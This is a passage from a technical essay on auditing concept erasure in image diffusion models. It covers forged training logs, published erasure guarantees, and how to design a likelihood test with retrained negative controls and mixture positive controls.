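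A developer could forge a training log that leaves out a photograph but leads to the same weights, and so claim to have unlearned the photograph without changing the model. An auditor who repeats the logged steps has to allow for small hardware differences, and a forged log can fit within that allowance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim is that the developer ran a particular algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a stated program ran.

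This fits the definition from Guo and colleagues, which describes a procedure and the range of models it produces, so a single set of weights can neither satisfy nor violate it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on a retrained model as generally not auditable. It instead uses a condition of statistical independence that a tester can check on the model's outputs.

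The argument doesn't rule out certificates for concepts, though. A forged training log hides how the weights were produced, but it can't change what the model generates. If a model draws churches once in 100 pictures, random sampling will find them.

### Proofs of concept erasure

Some recent erasure methods come with proofs about the concept itself. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) works on the encoded prompt. It estimates how strongly the concept is present in the encoding and subtracts a matching amount. With $g_c$ a score for the concept's presence and $e'$ the corrected encoding, the guarantee is

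$$g_c(e')\;\le\;\lambda_c\big(\xi+\delta_{\text{err}}\lVert\Delta e_{\text{erase}}\rVert\big),$$

apart from a small chance that the estimate of the concept's presence is badly off. Here $\Delta e_{\text{erase}}$ is the direction that the method subtracts, $\delta_{\text{err}}$ limits the error in that estimate, and $\lambda_c$ limits how fast the score can change. The term $\xi$ is the error from assuming that subtraction gives the encoding the prompt would have had without the concept.

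The proof is straightforward, but its value depends on measuring those constants for real prompts. It also covers only the encoded text, so the method has nothing to subtract when a user starts from a church seed with an empty prompt.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces SCORE, which aims to minimise the mutual information between the concept and the model's outputs, and claims formal proofs of security against adversarial probing. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the concept variable is whether the user asked for a church, zero mutual information means that asking makes no difference to the output. A model that put a church in 30% of its pictures whatever the prompt would meet that condition. A certificate would also need a bound on how often the concept appears overall, and evidence that training a real network reached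 the minimum that the proof assumes.

### A controlled likelihood test

A likelihood test could still give useful evidence if researchers measured how it behaves on models known to have or lack the concept. The most important of these is a capable model trained without the concept. It should have the same architecture, encoder and decoder as the model under test, and the same training data apart from the churches. Unlike the untrained network that Xiang and colleagues used, it should draw castles and town halls well. Researchers should also check in a large random sample that it rarely draws churches, because a model that composes them from other buildings can't serve as a negative control.

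One such control isn't enough because training runs differ, as Cho and colleagues found with the invented authors. Scoring more photographs can't make up for this, because it only measures the same network more precisely. With 19 independently trained controls, an auditor could set the threshold at the highest score among them. If the erased model were equivalent to another control, it would exceed that threshold only 5% of the time.

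The unedited model is the positive control and must score clearly above the threshold. Otherwise, a low score shows only that the test can't detect churches. A harder positive control is a mixture that draws one picture in 1,000 from the unedited model and the rest from a negative control. The tester knows the mixture's concept probability almost exactly. For any church picture, the mixture's log density is at most 6.9 (ln 1,000) below the unedited model's, so a test that classifies the mixture as clean can't support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

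The search also needs to use the same solver, number of steps, renoising rounds, restarts, prompt and guidance scale for every model. Changing only the number of renoising rounds can greatly change the NLL of recovered seeds, so an auditor who can adjust it after seeing the scores can influence the verdict. It is safest to tune the search on the unedited model and one spare control, choose the church pictures and the threshold, and publish the search settings, pictures and threshold before scoring the erased model. Since a model can fail to exceed a threshold just because the test is noisy, the auditor should also state in advance how large a difference from the controls would matter.

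Retraining 19 copies of a large image generator would cost more than most audits could justify. A cheaper design, borrowed from the TOFU benchmark, uses an invented concept, such as a style of building that exists nowhere. Researchers fine-tune copies of a model on the concept, erase it with the method under test, and use copies never trained on it as negative controls. This would show whether the test can detect a removed concept at all. But a concept learned in a few hours of fine-tuning may be stored differently in the weights than churches, which appeared throughout the model's original training, and may be easier to erase. A threshold set using the invented style would therefore need at least one check against a model retrained without a real concept.
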